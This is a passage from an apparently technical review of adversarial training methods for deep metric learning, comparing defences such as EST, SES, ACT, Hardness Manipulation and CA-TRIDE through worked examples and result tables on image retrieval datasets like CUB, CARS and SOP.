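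| CUB | 53.9 → 8.5 → 13.6 | 3.8 → 5.3 → 26.6 | 1.762 → 1.576 → 0.590 |
| CARS | 62.5 → 30.7 → 31.9 | 3.6 → 7.3 → 26.1 | 1.816 → 1.281 → 0.642 |
| SOP | 62.9 → 46.0 → 47.2 | 4.0 → 31.7 → 47.2 | 1.685 → 0.830 → 0.500 |

REST improved both R@1 and ERS on every dataset, which supports the argument. The relative gain in ERS was largest on CUB, but the model still retrieved poorly there. Its R@1 was 13.6%, about a quarter of the undefended model's, and fell to 1.1% under the attack that brings other classes closer than true matches.

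The improvement may be due to a stronger attack as well as better gradients. A shift of 2, the maximum, moves a vector to the opposite point on the sphere. If all three vectors of a triplet move this way, the distances between them stay the same and the attack has no effect. If the anchor stays in place while the other two move, the order reverses, because the image nearest to the anchor becomes the farthest. Shifts on the undefended CUB model averaged 1.76, so leaving the anchor clean may have made the attack stronger early in training.

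### Widening the margin

A larger margin keeps more triplets in training. For example, if an attack lowers a triplet's hardness to −0.5, the triplet's loss is zero with a margin of 0.2 but 0.3 with a margin of 0.8. Zhou and colleagues trained EST models with five margins on Fashion-MNIST.

| Margin | R@1 (%) | mAP (%) | ERS | Average largest shift | Cosine under targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
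| 0.2 | 78.6 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 0.381 | 0.955 |
| 0.4 | 81.0 | 64.0 | 42.6 | 0.662 | 0.764 |
| 0.6 | 78.0 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 0.649 | 0.533 |
| 0.8 | 77.1 | 60.7 | 63.9 | 0.434 | 0.232 |
| 1.0 | 73.9 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 0.565 | 0.422 |

ERS peaked at 63.9 with a margin of 0.8, compared with 36.4 at the usual 0.2, while mAP fell steadily as the margin grew. Zhou and colleagues take the higher ERS as evidence for their argument about lost triplets.

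The last two columns suggest that the larger margin also kept the embedding from shrinking. At a margin of 0.8, attacked queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.232 with their targets, a distance of about 1.24. Since the attack tries to reduce that distance, the clean images were probably at least as far apart. The average shift was larger in this more robust model than at a margin of 0.2 (0.434 against 0.381), but it was about a third of the typical distance or less, compared with more than half at 0.2.

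The earlier example, with half of the triplets at a hardness of 0.4 and half at −0.6, shows how the margin could have this effect. At a margin of 0.8, the average loss rises from 0.70 at full size to 0.77 at a third of the size and 0.80 at total collapse, so shrinking no longer reduces the loss.

Combining the larger margin with REST gave an ERS of 63.3, about the same as the larger margin alone, but raised mAP from 60.7% to 72.8%. Zhou and colleagues ran the margin experiment only on Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear how much a larger margin would help on CUB, where EST did worst.

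### Penalising the shift directly

A different approach is to learn the ranking from clean images and add the shift to the loss as a penalty. Zhou and colleagues call this Suppress the Embedding Shift (SES):

The SES loss adds the largest embedding shift of each triplet member to the triplet loss: L(SES) = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin) + Σ_{x ∈ {a, p, n}} max_r d(x + r, x), where a, p and n are the anchor, positive and negative, and r is the adversarial perturbation.

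This avoids both problems of EST. The triplet gradients come from the clean positions, and an attack cannot remove a hard triplet from training.

In the 2020 tests on MNIST, SES was somewhat more robust than EST when the models used cosine distance. The same strong attack raised candidates to 35.5% of the way down the ranking with SES and to 30.7% with EST, while R@1 was 97.4% with SES and 98.3% with EST. With Euclidean distance, the loss could grow without limit because the attack produced ever larger shifts, and giving the penalty much less weight did not help. The 2021 experiments scaled all vectors to length one, which caps each shift at 2.

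Even with that cap, shrinking the embedding lowers the penalty, because the shifts shrink with all the other distances. A clean triplet with a hardness below −0.2 has zero triplet loss, and its loss stays at zero as the embedding contracts until the hardness rises to −0.2. Total collapse gives a combined loss of 0.2, the margin plus a penalty of zero. An embedding that ranks its clean triplets perfectly has a lower loss only if its three shifts add up to less than 0.2, an average of about 0.067 each.

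The SES model that Zhou and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST in 2021 was well below that threshold, with an average shift of 0.022. Yet the targeted attack reached a cosine similarity of 0.964. These results seem contradictory, because the queries barely moved but ended up very close to unrelated images. Zhou and colleagues suggested that SES might reduce the shift by shrinking the embedding space.

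The two numbers together support the explanation that SES had packed the whole embedding into a small part of the sphere. A cosine of 0.964 corresponds to a distance of about 0.27. If the targeted attack could not move queries by more than about 0.022 on average, unrelated images were already within 0.29 of each other before the attack.

Shrinking alone cannot explain all of the model's robustness, because scaling every distance equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Altering a candidate to raise its rank moved it on average from 50% to 38.0% of the way down the ranking, compared with to 12.1% for EST and to 1.0% for the undefended model. The average shift was about 8% of the typical distance between images, so the embeddings had also become harder to move relative to the distances between them. However, the model was less accurate, with an R@1 of 71.2%, compared with 78.6% for EST and 87.6%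 without a defence.

SES measures each shift from a clean vector that the same network produces, so the network can lower the penalty by contracting the whole embedding, which also moves the clean vectors closer together. Kira and colleagues avoid this by comparing attacked queries with clean vectors from a frozen copy of the original model.

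## Limiting how hard the attacked triplets become

EST has little control over how hard its attacked triplets become. Two later methods set both the direction of the training attack and the point at which it stops. The Anti-Collapse Triplet (ACT), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2021, pulls the positive and the negative together and stops when their vectors meet. Hardness Manipulation (HM), which Zhou and Patel used in the collapse experiments described earlier, attacks all three images and stops when the triplet's hardness reaches a chosen target.

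### Pulling the positive and the negative together

ACT leaves the anchor clean to avoid misleading gradients, as REST does. Starting from the clean positive and negative, PGD looks for perturbations within the budget that bring their vectors as close together as possible:

minimise over r₂ and r₃: d(p + r₂, n + r₃).

The network then trains to separate the two again:

L(ACT) = max(0, d(a, p + r₂) − d(a, n + r₃) + margin).

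If the attack leaves the two vectors a distance g apart, their distances to the anchor differ by at most g. The hardness of the attacked triplet therefore lies between −g and g, and its loss is at most margin + g. When the vectors meet, g and the hardness are both zero, so the loss equals the margin wherever the anchor is. The attack is then complete, so a larger budget would not make the triplet harder.

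An attack that maximises the loss would continue past this point. Suppose the anchor, positive and negative lie on a line at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives a clean hardness of −0.4. The table shows the loss for a margin of 0.2 when an attacker can move the positive and the negative each by up to a given distance.

| Largest shift | Loss under ACT | Loss under an attack that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
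| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a shift of 0.40, the loss-maximising attack makes the positive and the negative trade places, while ACT stops with both at 0.7.

The network can still learn at the meeting point, even though the pull on the positive and the push on the negative are then equal and opposite. In a collapsed network, these forces cancel because the network responds to all images in nearly the same way. Under ACT, the two vectors coincide only because of the attack, and the images still show different birds. To separate the vectors, the network has to rely on features that the perturbation has not erased. The margin, which Zhou and colleagues call the anti-collapse strength, determines how far apart the network must move them before the loss reaches zero.

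ACT can also make a triplet easier. If a triplet is in the wrong order, with the positive at distance 0.9 from the anchor and the negative at 0.5, the clean loss is 0.6, and bringing the positive and negative together lowers it to 0.2. This may explain why ACT depends so much on the sampling method. On CUB, ERS was 39.4 with semi-hard sampling, 33.9 with random, 24.2 with soft-hard and 12.6 with distance-weighted. Semi-hard triplets are always in the right order, so a successful attack makes them harder. Soft-hard and distance-weighted sampling supply more triplets in the wrong order, which ACT makes easier.

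At a hardness of zero, a working network has no lower loss than a collapsed one, and an HM model with a fixed target of zero did collapse. ACT probably avoids this because it approaches zero without passing it. If the attack does not fully close the gap between the vectors, the hardness of a correctly ordered triplet usually stays below zero, and that of an incorrectly ordered one falls towards zero. HM stops only once hardness has reached or passed the target, and it leaves triplets that are already harder unchanged. With a target of zero, the average loss can therefore exceed the margin, which favours collapse.

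ACT performed much better than EST. With 32 PGD steps and random sampling on CUB, ACT reached an R@1 of 27.5% and an ERS of 33.9, compared with 8.5% and 5.3 for EST. The embedding also did not shrink much. The targeted mismatch attack brought queries to an average cosine similarity of 0.472 with unrelated images, so they were still about 1.03 apart after the attack.

### Why a short attack teaches little

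ACT depends on the attack succeeding. In the example above, a shift of 0.05 moves the positive to 0.55 and the negative to 0.85. The triplet is harder, but its loss is still zero, so the network learns nothing from it.

The number of PGD steps determines how much of the budget an attack can use. In these experiments, each step changes a pixel by 1/255 and the budget is 8/255, so two steps can use only a quarter of the budget, four steps half, and eight steps all of it. Further steps let the attack correct earlier ones, but the total change to any pixel still cannot exceed 8/255.

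ACT's results on CUB follow this pattern. With random sampling, ERS was 5.8 after training with 2 steps and 13.9 with 4, then jumped to 31.3 with 8. It was 34.7 with 16 steps and 33.9 with 32. The model trained with 2 steps was barely more robust than an undefended one (ERS 3.8), yet its R@1 was 46.5%, compared with 53.9% for the undefended model.

Zhou and colleagues also trained ACT with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step the size of the whole budget. ERS on CUB was 18.9, more than three times the score for two small steps, so the size of the perturbation apparently matters more here than the number of gradients the attacker computes. But a single large step still does much worse than eight small ones, because it cannot change direction and often fails to bring the two vectors together.

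### Raising hardness to a chosen target

HM makes the stopping point adjustable. Let T be the target hardness and H′ the hardness of the attacked triplet. PGD then looks for perturbations of all three images that solve

minimise over r₁, r₂ and r₃: max(0, T − H′)².

The objective measures how far the triplet still falls short of the target. It is zero once H′ reaches T, and the attack stops there. The network then trains on the attacked triplet with the ordinary triplet loss.

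Although the objective contains a target, each step is the same as in an attack that simply maximises hardness. PGD moves against the gradient of the objective. For any perturbation r, and as long as H′ is below T, this direction is

−∂/∂r (T − H′)² = 2(T − H′) · ∂H′/∂r.

The factor 2(T − H′) is positive, so it changes the gradient's size but not its sign, and PGD uses only the sign. Inside the margin, the triplet loss is hardness plus a constant, so the same step also increases the loss. Zhou and Patel therefore describe HM as directly maximising the loss but stopping partway. HM can also attack triplets outside the margin, where the triplet loss is flat and gives PGD no direction.

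A triplet whose anchor is 0.80 from the positive and 0.95 from the negative has a hardness of −0.15. Suppose the target hardness is −0.05, and each PGD step increases the distance to the positive by 0.02 and reduces the distance to the negative by 0.02, raising hardness by 0.04.

| PGD steps taken | Hardness | Shortfall | Objective | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.05 |
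| 1 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The third step slightly overshoots the target. The gradient is then zero, so any remaining steps don't change the images. The network trains on a loss of 0.17, which is more than three times the clean loss but below the 0.2 of a collapsed network. If the attack had run for eight steps at the same rate, hardness would have reached 0.17 and the loss 0.37, so the network could have lowered its loss by collapsing.

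HM becomes a more familiar kind of training at either extreme of its target. If the target is −0.15, the triplet's own hardness, the objective starts at zero and the network trains on clean images. If the target is 2, the highest possible hardness, the attack uses all its steps and HM becomes full min-max adversarial training. Useful targets lie between these extremes.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced a similar method for image classifiers, *friendly adversarial training*, which stops PGD once the current model misclassifies the image. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attacks grow stronger during training.

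### HM and ACT at the same number of steps

Zhou and Patel tested a grid of source and target triplets and continued with the two pairings that added the most robustness without collapse. Both pairings use semi-hard targets. Their published code allows about 1,800 configurations, but they note that most do not work.

The attack changes most triplets in a batch when the sources are random, because most are easier than their targets. With soft-hard sources, a large share are already harder than their targets and stay clean, so the network trains on a mixture of attacked triplets and difficult clean ones.

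The table gives R@1 (in per cent) and ERS for ResNet-18 models on CUB. Without a defence, random sampling has an R@1 of 53.9 and an ERS of 3.8, while soft-hard sampling has 55.7 and 6.2.

| PGD steps in training | ACT, random | ACT, soft-hard | HM, random source | HM, soft-hard source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.5 / 5.8 | 53.0 / 5.1 | 34.3 / 18.1 | 44.5 / 11.6 |
| 4 | 38.4 / 13.9 | 49.3 / 7.1 | 30.7 / 27.1 | 40.6 / 22.1 |
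| 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 42.8 / 18.7 | 27.0 / 35.1 | 38.4 / 29.6 |
| 16 | 28.6 / 34.7 | 40.5 / 23.7 | 23.8 / 38.0 | 37.4 / 34.8 |
| 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 39.4 / 24.2 | 23.1 / 38.0 | 35.3 / 35.7 |

HM gains far more than ACT from short attacks. With two steps and random sampling, its ERS was 18.1, three times ACT's. Each HM step raises hardness directly, so the network can learn even from an unfinished attack, whereas ACT's steps raise hardness only as a side effect of bringing two vectors together.

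HM also lost clean accuracy in gaining this robustness, so the comparison changes at similar R@1. With soft-hard sampling, HM at 4 steps and ACT at 16 had almost the same R@1 (40.6% and 40.5%), and ACT had a slightly higher ERS (23.7 against 22.1). However, HM needed only 5 forward and backward passes per training update, compared with 17 for ACT. ACT then levelled off at an ERS of about 24, while HM with more steps reached 35.7 at an R@1 of 35.3%. With random sampling, ACT did better at a similar R@1, with an ERS of 31.3 at 8 steps compared with 27.1 for HM at 4.

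Sampling had a larger effect on clean accuracy than the choice of method. At 32 steps, switching from random to soft-hard sampling raised R@1 by 11.9 points for ACT and 12.2 for HM. With the same sampling, HM's R@1 was about 4 points below ACT's. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that their method's high clean accuracy comes largely from soft-hard sampling rather than their own contribution. They add that ACT could not reach the same robustness with that sampling, which the table confirms. At 32 steps, switching to soft-hard sampling lowered ERS by 9.7 points for ACT but only 2.3 for HM.

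The table does not include ACT with semi-hard sampling, the strongest version of ACT in the 2021 experiments. That version's ERS of 39.4 is higher than any in the table, so HM's lead in robustness depends partly on which version of ACT it is compared with.

### Raising the target during training

When the target comes from another clean triplet, the attack weakens late in training. As the network learns, most clean triplets move towards a hardness of −0.2, where the loss reaches zero, so the source and the target differ less and less. Zhou and Patel suspected a different problem early in training, when strong attacks may stop the network from learning a good embedding of clean images.

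They therefore proposed a target that rises as the training loss falls, called the Linear Gradual Adversary (LGA). It divides the loss from the previous update by a constant u, limits the result to 1 and multiplies it by minus the margin:

T = −margin · min(u, previous loss) / u.

Zhou and Patel set u equal to the margin of 0.2, which simplifies the formula to

T = −min(0.2, previous loss).

The target is −0.2 while the loss is 0.2 or more. A loss of 0.15 gives a target of −0.15, and a loss of 0.05 gives −0.05, as in the worked example. A much larger u would make the attack too strong from the start. If u were 2.2, the highest possible loss, a previous loss of 0.2 would already put the target at about −0.02.

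The target always stays between minus the margin and zero, the range of semi-hard triplets. Lower targets would leave the network little to learn from, and higher ones would make collapse more likely. Zhou and Patel chose this range because semi-hard targets had worked best among the pairings they tested.

The idea of making training harder as the network improves predates this defence. *Hardness-Aware Deep Metric Learning* (2019) did this without attacks by creating synthetic training examples in the embedding space and making them harder as the average loss fell. Kira and colleagues follow a fixed schedule and change the perturbation budget instead of the hardness. They use no attacks in the first epoch, then raise the budget over five epochs from a tenth of its final value to the full amount.

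The next table compares targets for HM with soft-hard sources and 8 PGD steps on CUB. The boosted target is the hardness of a semi-hard triplet plus an amount that grows to at most 0.1 as the training loss falls.

| Target | R@1 (%) | ERS | Average largest shift | Cosine under targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-hard triplet | 38.4 | 29.6 | 0.722 | 0.680 |
| Semi-hard triplet, boosted | 36.5 | 33.8 | 0.628 | 0.667 |
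| Fixed at −0.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 0.850 | 0.541 |
| Fixed at −0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Rising (LGA) | 38.0 | 32.4 | 0.783 | 0.567 |

Compared with semi-hard targets, LGA raised ERS by 2.8 points and lowered R@1 by 0.4 points. Its advantage over a fixed target is less clear, because it did not improve both accuracy and robustness. A fixed target of −0.1 gave a higher ERS but a lower R@1 than LGA. The same was true at 32 steps, where the fixed target reached an R@1 of 34.7% and an ERS of 37.0, compared with 36.5% and 35.9 for LGA.

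LGA's scores resemble those of fixed targets partly because its target does not rise far. Zhou and Patel observed that the training loss settled at around half the margin, or 0.1, so LGA seldom set targets above −0.1. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, but the formula also leads to this value. If the previous loss is ℓ and every attacked triplet lands exactly on its target, the next loss is 0.2 − ℓ. A low loss therefore leads to a harder attack and a higher loss at the next update, and the loss stays constant only at 0.1.

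Training with a fixed target of −0.2 gave an ERS of 31.2, compared with 6.2 for soft-hard training without attacks. This is surprising because a triplet that lands exactly on this target has zero loss. Most likely, the last PGD step often carries a triplet well past the target. If so, the actual hardness of the attacked triplets depends on the step size as well as the target.

Targets closer to zero also shrank the embedding. When the fixed target changed from −0.2 to −0.1, the average shift fell from 0.850 to 0.633, but attacked queries ended up closer to unrelated images. The cosine similarity between them rose from 0.541 to 0.668, which is a drop in distance from 0.96 to 0.81. With a target of zero, the trend continues until the embedding collapses completely.

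Tian and colleagues criticise HM for avoiding collapse by restricting the strength of the attack, which limits how robust training can make the model. In their own method, they found that hardness was an unreliable signal for when to stop a stronger attack, and a model that used it collapsed much as in direct adversarial training. They argue that a collapse appears in average hardness only after it has happened, because the average gives no special weight to the images closest to the anchor.

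### Protecting the order within a class

The triplet loss separates classes but does not preserve the order of images within a class, which some ranking attacks try to change. HM produces an attacked version of the anchor, so Zhou and Patel could add an intra-class structure (ICS) term that compares it with the clean images. ACT has no attacked anchor and cannot use the term. If a′ is the attacked anchor, the addition to the loss is

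L(ICS) = λ · max(0, d(a, a′) − d(a, p)),

where a and p are clean and the weight λ is usually 0.5. The term is positive when the attack moves the anchor farther than the distance between the anchor and another image of its class. Training then pulls the attacked anchor back towards its clean position and pushes the clean positive away.

The table shows the effect of adding the term to four HM models, trained with 8 steps on CUB.

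| Source and target | R@1 (%) | ERS | Average largest shift | Cosine under targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, semi-hard | 27.0 → 25.6 | 35.1 → 39.0 | 0.867 → 0.766 | 0.535 → 0.497 |
| Random, LGA | 24.8 → 25.7 | 37.3 → 40.2 | 0.846 → 0.725 | 0.452 → 0.464 |
| Soft-hard, semi-hard | 38.4 → 36.9 | 29.6 → 32.3 | 0.722 → 0.446 | 0.680 → 0.850 |
| Soft-hard, LGA | 38.0 → 37.2 | 32.4 → 33.5 | 0.783 → 0.487 | 0.567 → 0.806 |

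ERS rose in all four cases. But in the LGA model with soft-hard sources, the cosine under the targeted attack also rose, from 0.567 to 0.806, and Zhou and Patel report that the term makes collapse more likely. Doubling the term's weight raised the cosine to 0.907 and lowered R@1 to 36.0%, while ERS gained only another 0.2 points.

This can happen because the term has no margin, so scaling every distance by the same factor scales the term too. If the attacked anchor is 0.5 from its clean position and the positive is 0.3 away, the term adds 0.10 to the loss. If both distances are halved, it adds 0.05, and at total collapse, when every distance is zero, it adds nothing. There was little sign of this effect with random sources, which suggests that the harder triplets from soft-hard sampling also contribute.

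Most of the reduction in the embedding shift came from shrinking distances between embeddings. In the LGA model with soft-hard sources, the shift fell by 38%, from 0.783 to 0.487, while the distance between attacked queries and their unrelated targets fell by 33%, from 0.93 to 0.62. The shift therefore fell only from 84% to 78% of that distance.

ERS partly hides the shrinkage, because it rises when shifts are small and falls when cosines are high. In this model's score, the smaller shift added 1.5 points and the higher cosine subtracted 2.4. The other eight entries together added 1.9 points, so the model did become somewhat harder to attack in other ways. The benefit disappeared with longer attacks of 32 steps, where the term left ERS almost unchanged (35.9 without it and 36.0 with it) and lowered R@1 from 36.5% to 34.9%.

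Tian and colleagues consider the targeted attack an unfair test because it uses cosine similarity, while the models train with Euclidean distance. They also point out that models that better resist other attacks tend to do worse on this one, and they leave it out of the score they propose to replace ERS. But cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank unit-length vectors in the same order, so the mismatch cannot explain the high values. Shrinkage can explain them, because unrelated images that are close together before an attack also have a high cosine similarity after it.

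## Choosing which images in a triplet to perturb

A metric loss compares several images, so the defender must choose which ones the training attack may change. EST and HM attack all three images in a triplet, while REST and ACT leave the anchor clean. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out the options in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* and tested one of the simplest.

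### From the whole training set to a single image

The most complete option gives every training image one perturbation and optimises all of them together:

minimise over θ [ maximum over δ₁, …, δ_N of the average loss over all triplets ].

This is hard because triplets share images. Panum and colleagues trained on batches of 112 images, two from each class, so each image belongs to 330 possible triplets, and perturbing it changes the loss of every one. Across a whole dataset, the attacker would have to optimise thousands of linked perturbations before each weight update. Panum and colleagues rejected this option because it required too much computation and was poorly suited to the usual ways of sampling triplets.

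One backward pass gives the gradients for all the images in a batch, so attacking them jointly is computationally practical. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, used a joint attack to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They perturbed all the images in a batch together to maximise the batch's loss and left the captions clean. The resulting model outperformed earlier fine-tuning methods on 14 classification datasets. However, Xing and colleagues also changed the training images and the loss, so this comparison does not isolate the joint attack's effect.

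Panum and colleagues instead moved the maximum inside the average, so that each triplet has its own perturbation. If the attack may change only the positive, the problem becomes

minimise over θ the average over triplets of [ maximum over δ of L(a, p + δ, n) ].

They also proposed keeping the triplet clean and adding the largest embedding shift to the loss as a penalty, much as SES does, but they give no separate results for this.

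They attacked only the positive in their experiments. They avoided the negative because training can become unstable when negatives get too close to the anchor. Attacking only the positive also limits how hard a triplet can become. If an attack can move each vector by at most s, moving the positive alone raises hardness by at most s, compared with 2s for the anchor alone and 4s for all three images.

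To save time, they computed each training perturbation with a single gradient step from a random starting point. They trained ResNet-50 models with the triplet loss and with the contrastive loss, which pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes apart pairs from different classes. Besides CUB, CARS and SOP, they used VisualPhish, a set of 10,558 screenshots of genuine websites and phishing sites that imitate them. The table shows how adversarial training changed R@1, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The test attack was PGD with five steps and a budget of 0.01, about 2.5/255.

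| Dataset | Contrastive, clean | Contrastive, attacked | Triplet, clean | Triplet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 59.1 → 58.2 | 3.9 → 20.3 | 59.3 → 53.4 | 4.0 → 16.9 |
| CARS | 74.0 → 72.1 | 1.4 → 35.7 | 74.0 → 71.9 | 0.7 → 36.2 |
| SOP | 71.8 → 66.7 | 0.7 → 53.6 | 69.6 → 64.0 | 0.2 → 39.3 |
| VisualPhish | 78.2 → 76.8 | 35.7 → 56.7 | 81.9 → 79.1 | 20.8 → 54.7 |

Attacking one image was enough to make the models much more robust, and it lowered clean R@1 by 0.9 to 5.9 points. HM and ACT lowered it far more on CUB, but their networks were smaller and were trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, about three times the limit used here. The test here was also easier, with only five PGD steps and no attacks that raise or lower the rank of chosen candidates.

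### Sharing the work among three images

Tian and colleagues argue that attacking all three images at once weakens training, because each image has to move only a little to reach a given hardness. Suppose the anchor lies on a line between the positive and the negative, 0.40 from the positive and 0.60 from the negative. Hardness is −0.20, and the attack has to raise it to zero.

| Images attacked | Positive | Anchor | Negative | Shift per image |
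|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Anchor | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Positive and negative | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All three | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

In each attacked row, the anchor ends up 0.50 from both of the other images. When all three move, each covers half the distance, so the network learns to resist smaller shifts.

The factor of two is exact only when the three points lie on a line. If the positive and the negative lie at right angles as seen from the anchor, no single direction leads straight away from the positive and straight towards the negative, so the anchor has to move about 0.14. The positive and the negative can still move along the lines joining them to the anchor, so they need only 0.10 each. If all three move, they need about 0.06 each.

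This argument applies to attacks that stop at a chosen hardness, as HM does. An attack that always used its whole budget would not need to move each image less when it perturbed more of them.

In Tian and colleagues' training runs, attacks on the anchor alone or on the positive and negative produced larger shifts relative to the mean distance than HM did, up to almost four times as large. But these attacks also stop at a different point from HM, so the number of images perturbed may not explain the whole difference.

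### Alternating between the anchor and the candidates

Tian and colleagues' method, CA-TRIDE (collapse-aware triplet decoupling), therefore never attacks all three images at once. Training on each batch has four steps:

1. Sample semi-hard triplets. The range of distances allowed for the negative narrows by a quarter over the course of training.
2. Choose the images to attack. The first batch attacks the candidates (the positives and negatives), the next attacks the anchors, and so on in turn.
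3. Run up to 16 PGD steps to make the triplets harder, and stop early if a measure of impending collapse reaches its limit.
4. Update the weights using the attacked triplets.

The attack also grows stronger during training because its step size rises in proportion to the epoch number, reaching 1/255 at epoch 100. Sixteen steps therefore cannot reach the full perturbation limit of 8/255 until epoch 50.

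### Using the closest images to stop the attack

The measure in step 3, which Tian and colleagues call collapseness, is a version of average hardness that gives more weight to images near the anchor:

C = D(a,p) − D(a,n).

Here D is a weighted average of the distances in the batch. For the positives, the formula is

D(a,p) = Σ wᵢ d(aᵢ,pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−λ (d(aᵢ,pᵢ) − smallest distance)),

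and the negatives have the same formula with n in place of p. With λ = 0, every weight is 1 and C equals average hardness. The larger λ is, the more the closest images dominate.

Suppose a batch has two triplets. In the first, the positive is 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is 0.4, so they are in the wrong order. In the second, the distances are 0.6 and 1.0. Average hardness is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15, which looks safe because the distant negative raises the average. With λ = 10, that negative has a weight of only 0.002, so D(a,n) is 0.40. D(a,p) is 0.53, so C is 0.53 − 0.40 = 0.13, which reflects the misordered triplet.

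When attacking candidates, PGD minimises

max(−C, 0).

This objective reaches zero when C does, and the attack then stops. In the example, the attack would not start, whereas one aiming for an average hardness of zero would make the batch harder. This difference may explain why training collapsed when Tian and colleagues used hardness in place of C.

The measure depends on the scale of the embedding. If every distance in the example shrinks to a tenth, the weights become more equal and C falls to −0.007, even though the images stay in the same order. The attack could then start again on an embedding that had already shrunk badly. A larger λ compensates for small distances, which may partly explain why Tian and colleagues used 10 on CUB and 2 on SOP, where their models kept images more than twice as far apart. They link the choice instead to how much the classes overlap, measured by the ratio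 of within-class to between-class distances (0.79 on CUB and 0.66 on SOP). To make the comparison fair, they picked the values that brought clean R@1 closest to HM's. Setting λ too high raised clean accuracy further but made the models less robust.

### An extra push towards the nearest negatives

Attacks on R@1 need to change only the top of the ranking, so CA-TRIDE adds two terms to the batches in which it attacks anchors. The first changes the attack. If a′ is the attacked anchor and N′ the half of the negatives nearest to the anchors, PGD minimises

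max(−C + Δ, 0), with Δ = exp(max(C, 0)) · ( d(a′, N′) − d(a′, a) ).

Minimising Δ pulls the anchor towards the nearest negatives and away from its own clean position. Tian and colleagues say the term takes effect only when C approaches zero. But in their formula the exponential factor equals 1 whenever C is negative, so the term is active from the first step.

Anchor attacks can also go past the limit that stops candidate attacks. Suppose C has reached zero, the anchor has moved by 0.10, and the nearest negatives are 0.30 away on average. Δ is then 0.20, so the objective is still positive and the attack continues.

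The second term changes the training loss. It is a small triplet loss on the nearest half of the positives, P′, and the nearest half of the negatives:

0.5 · ( d(a′, P′) − d(a′, N′) + 0.04 ).

### What alternation adds

To see what each part contributes, Tian and colleagues trained variants of CA-TRIDE on CUB. They scored the variants with ERS and with their replacement for it, the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS), which measures how far each attack falls short of its aim. In the table below, the two middle columns give the mean ARS for the four attacks that raise or lower candidates (CA+, CA−, QA+ and QA−) and for three attacks on R@1 (ES:R, LTM and GTM).

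| Training attack | Clean R@1 (%) | Attacks on rank | Attacks on R@1 | ERS | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 34.2 | 48.3 | 61.4 | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| Candidates only | 33.8 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 37.9 | 48.5 |
| Alternating, no extra terms | 32.7 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Alternating, extra attack term | 34.6 | 56.8 | 57.8 | 38.4 | 50.6 |
| Alternating, both extra terms | 34.9 | 55.5 | 61.9 | 38.6 | 51.6 |

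Training on attacked anchors protected better against attacks on R@1, and training on attacked candidates protected better against attacks on rank. The full method came close to the better of the two against both kinds of attack and had the best overall scores.

The candidate-only model resisted QA+, in which the attacker alters the query to raise a candidate's rank, better than the anchor-only model. It scored 52.2, compared with 35.6 for the anchor-only model and 41.8 for the full method. The opposite might have been expected, since the anchor serves as the query and the anchor-only model was trained on attacked anchors.

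Much of the method's benefit came from pushing anchors harder towards their nearest negatives, and alternation alone does not explain its lead. Without the extra attack term and extra training loss, the alternating model had an ARS of 39.3, well below the 48.5 of the candidate-only model, which has no anchor attacks and so cannot use either. Adding the attack term raised the alternating model's ARS by 11.3 points, and adding the training loss raised it by another 1.0.

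On CUB, CA-TRIDE also took 15% less time to train than HM, averaging 470 minutes over five runs, compared with 550 for HM on the same graphics card. The difference is smaller than one might expect, since CA-TRIDE used 16 PGD steps and HM used 32. Either each of CA-TRIDE's steps takes longer, or much of the training time is spent on something other than the attack.

Paket and Baytaş (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, attacked a pretrained network once and used the results to train only a small mapping applied to its embeddings. This takes much less computation than attacking the current model at every update, but the training attacks do not adapt as the mapping changes.

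### Which images an attacker can reach

The choice can also be based on which images an attacker could alter in practice. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, points out that a search compares a new image with stored vectors, so an attacker who controls only the query can change only one of the two vectors in each comparison. When a system clusters new images, an attacker may be able to change both.

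For this harder case, Ke trained an ensemble of models on different parts of the data. The training attack moves each image away from its own clean vector, as in EST, but uses the gradients of all the models together. On CUB, with a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps, the ensemble's R@1 under attack was 24.0%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary adversarial training of one model and 7.2% without a defence. Clean R@1 was about 53% in all three cases. A simpler ensemble of three separately trained models reached only 17.9% under attack, so combining models was not enough by itself.

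In place recognition, the operator builds the database in advance and an attacker cannot write to it, so Kira and colleagues perturbed only the query during training. They trained the network to keep the attacked query close to the correct picture farthest from the query, so that more queries contribute to training. Defending the closest correct picture would be enough for R@1, but once that picture is safe, the loss is nearly zero and the network learns little.

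On SuperVLAD, perturbing the farthest image gave an R@1 of 47.3%, averaged over attacks of 2/255 and 4/255 on validation images, compared with 42.1% for perturbing the closest. Repeated runs of the same variant differed by at most 1.1 points. On the four test sets, R@1 at 4/255 rose by 1.3 to 7.2 points, and clean R@1 fell by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

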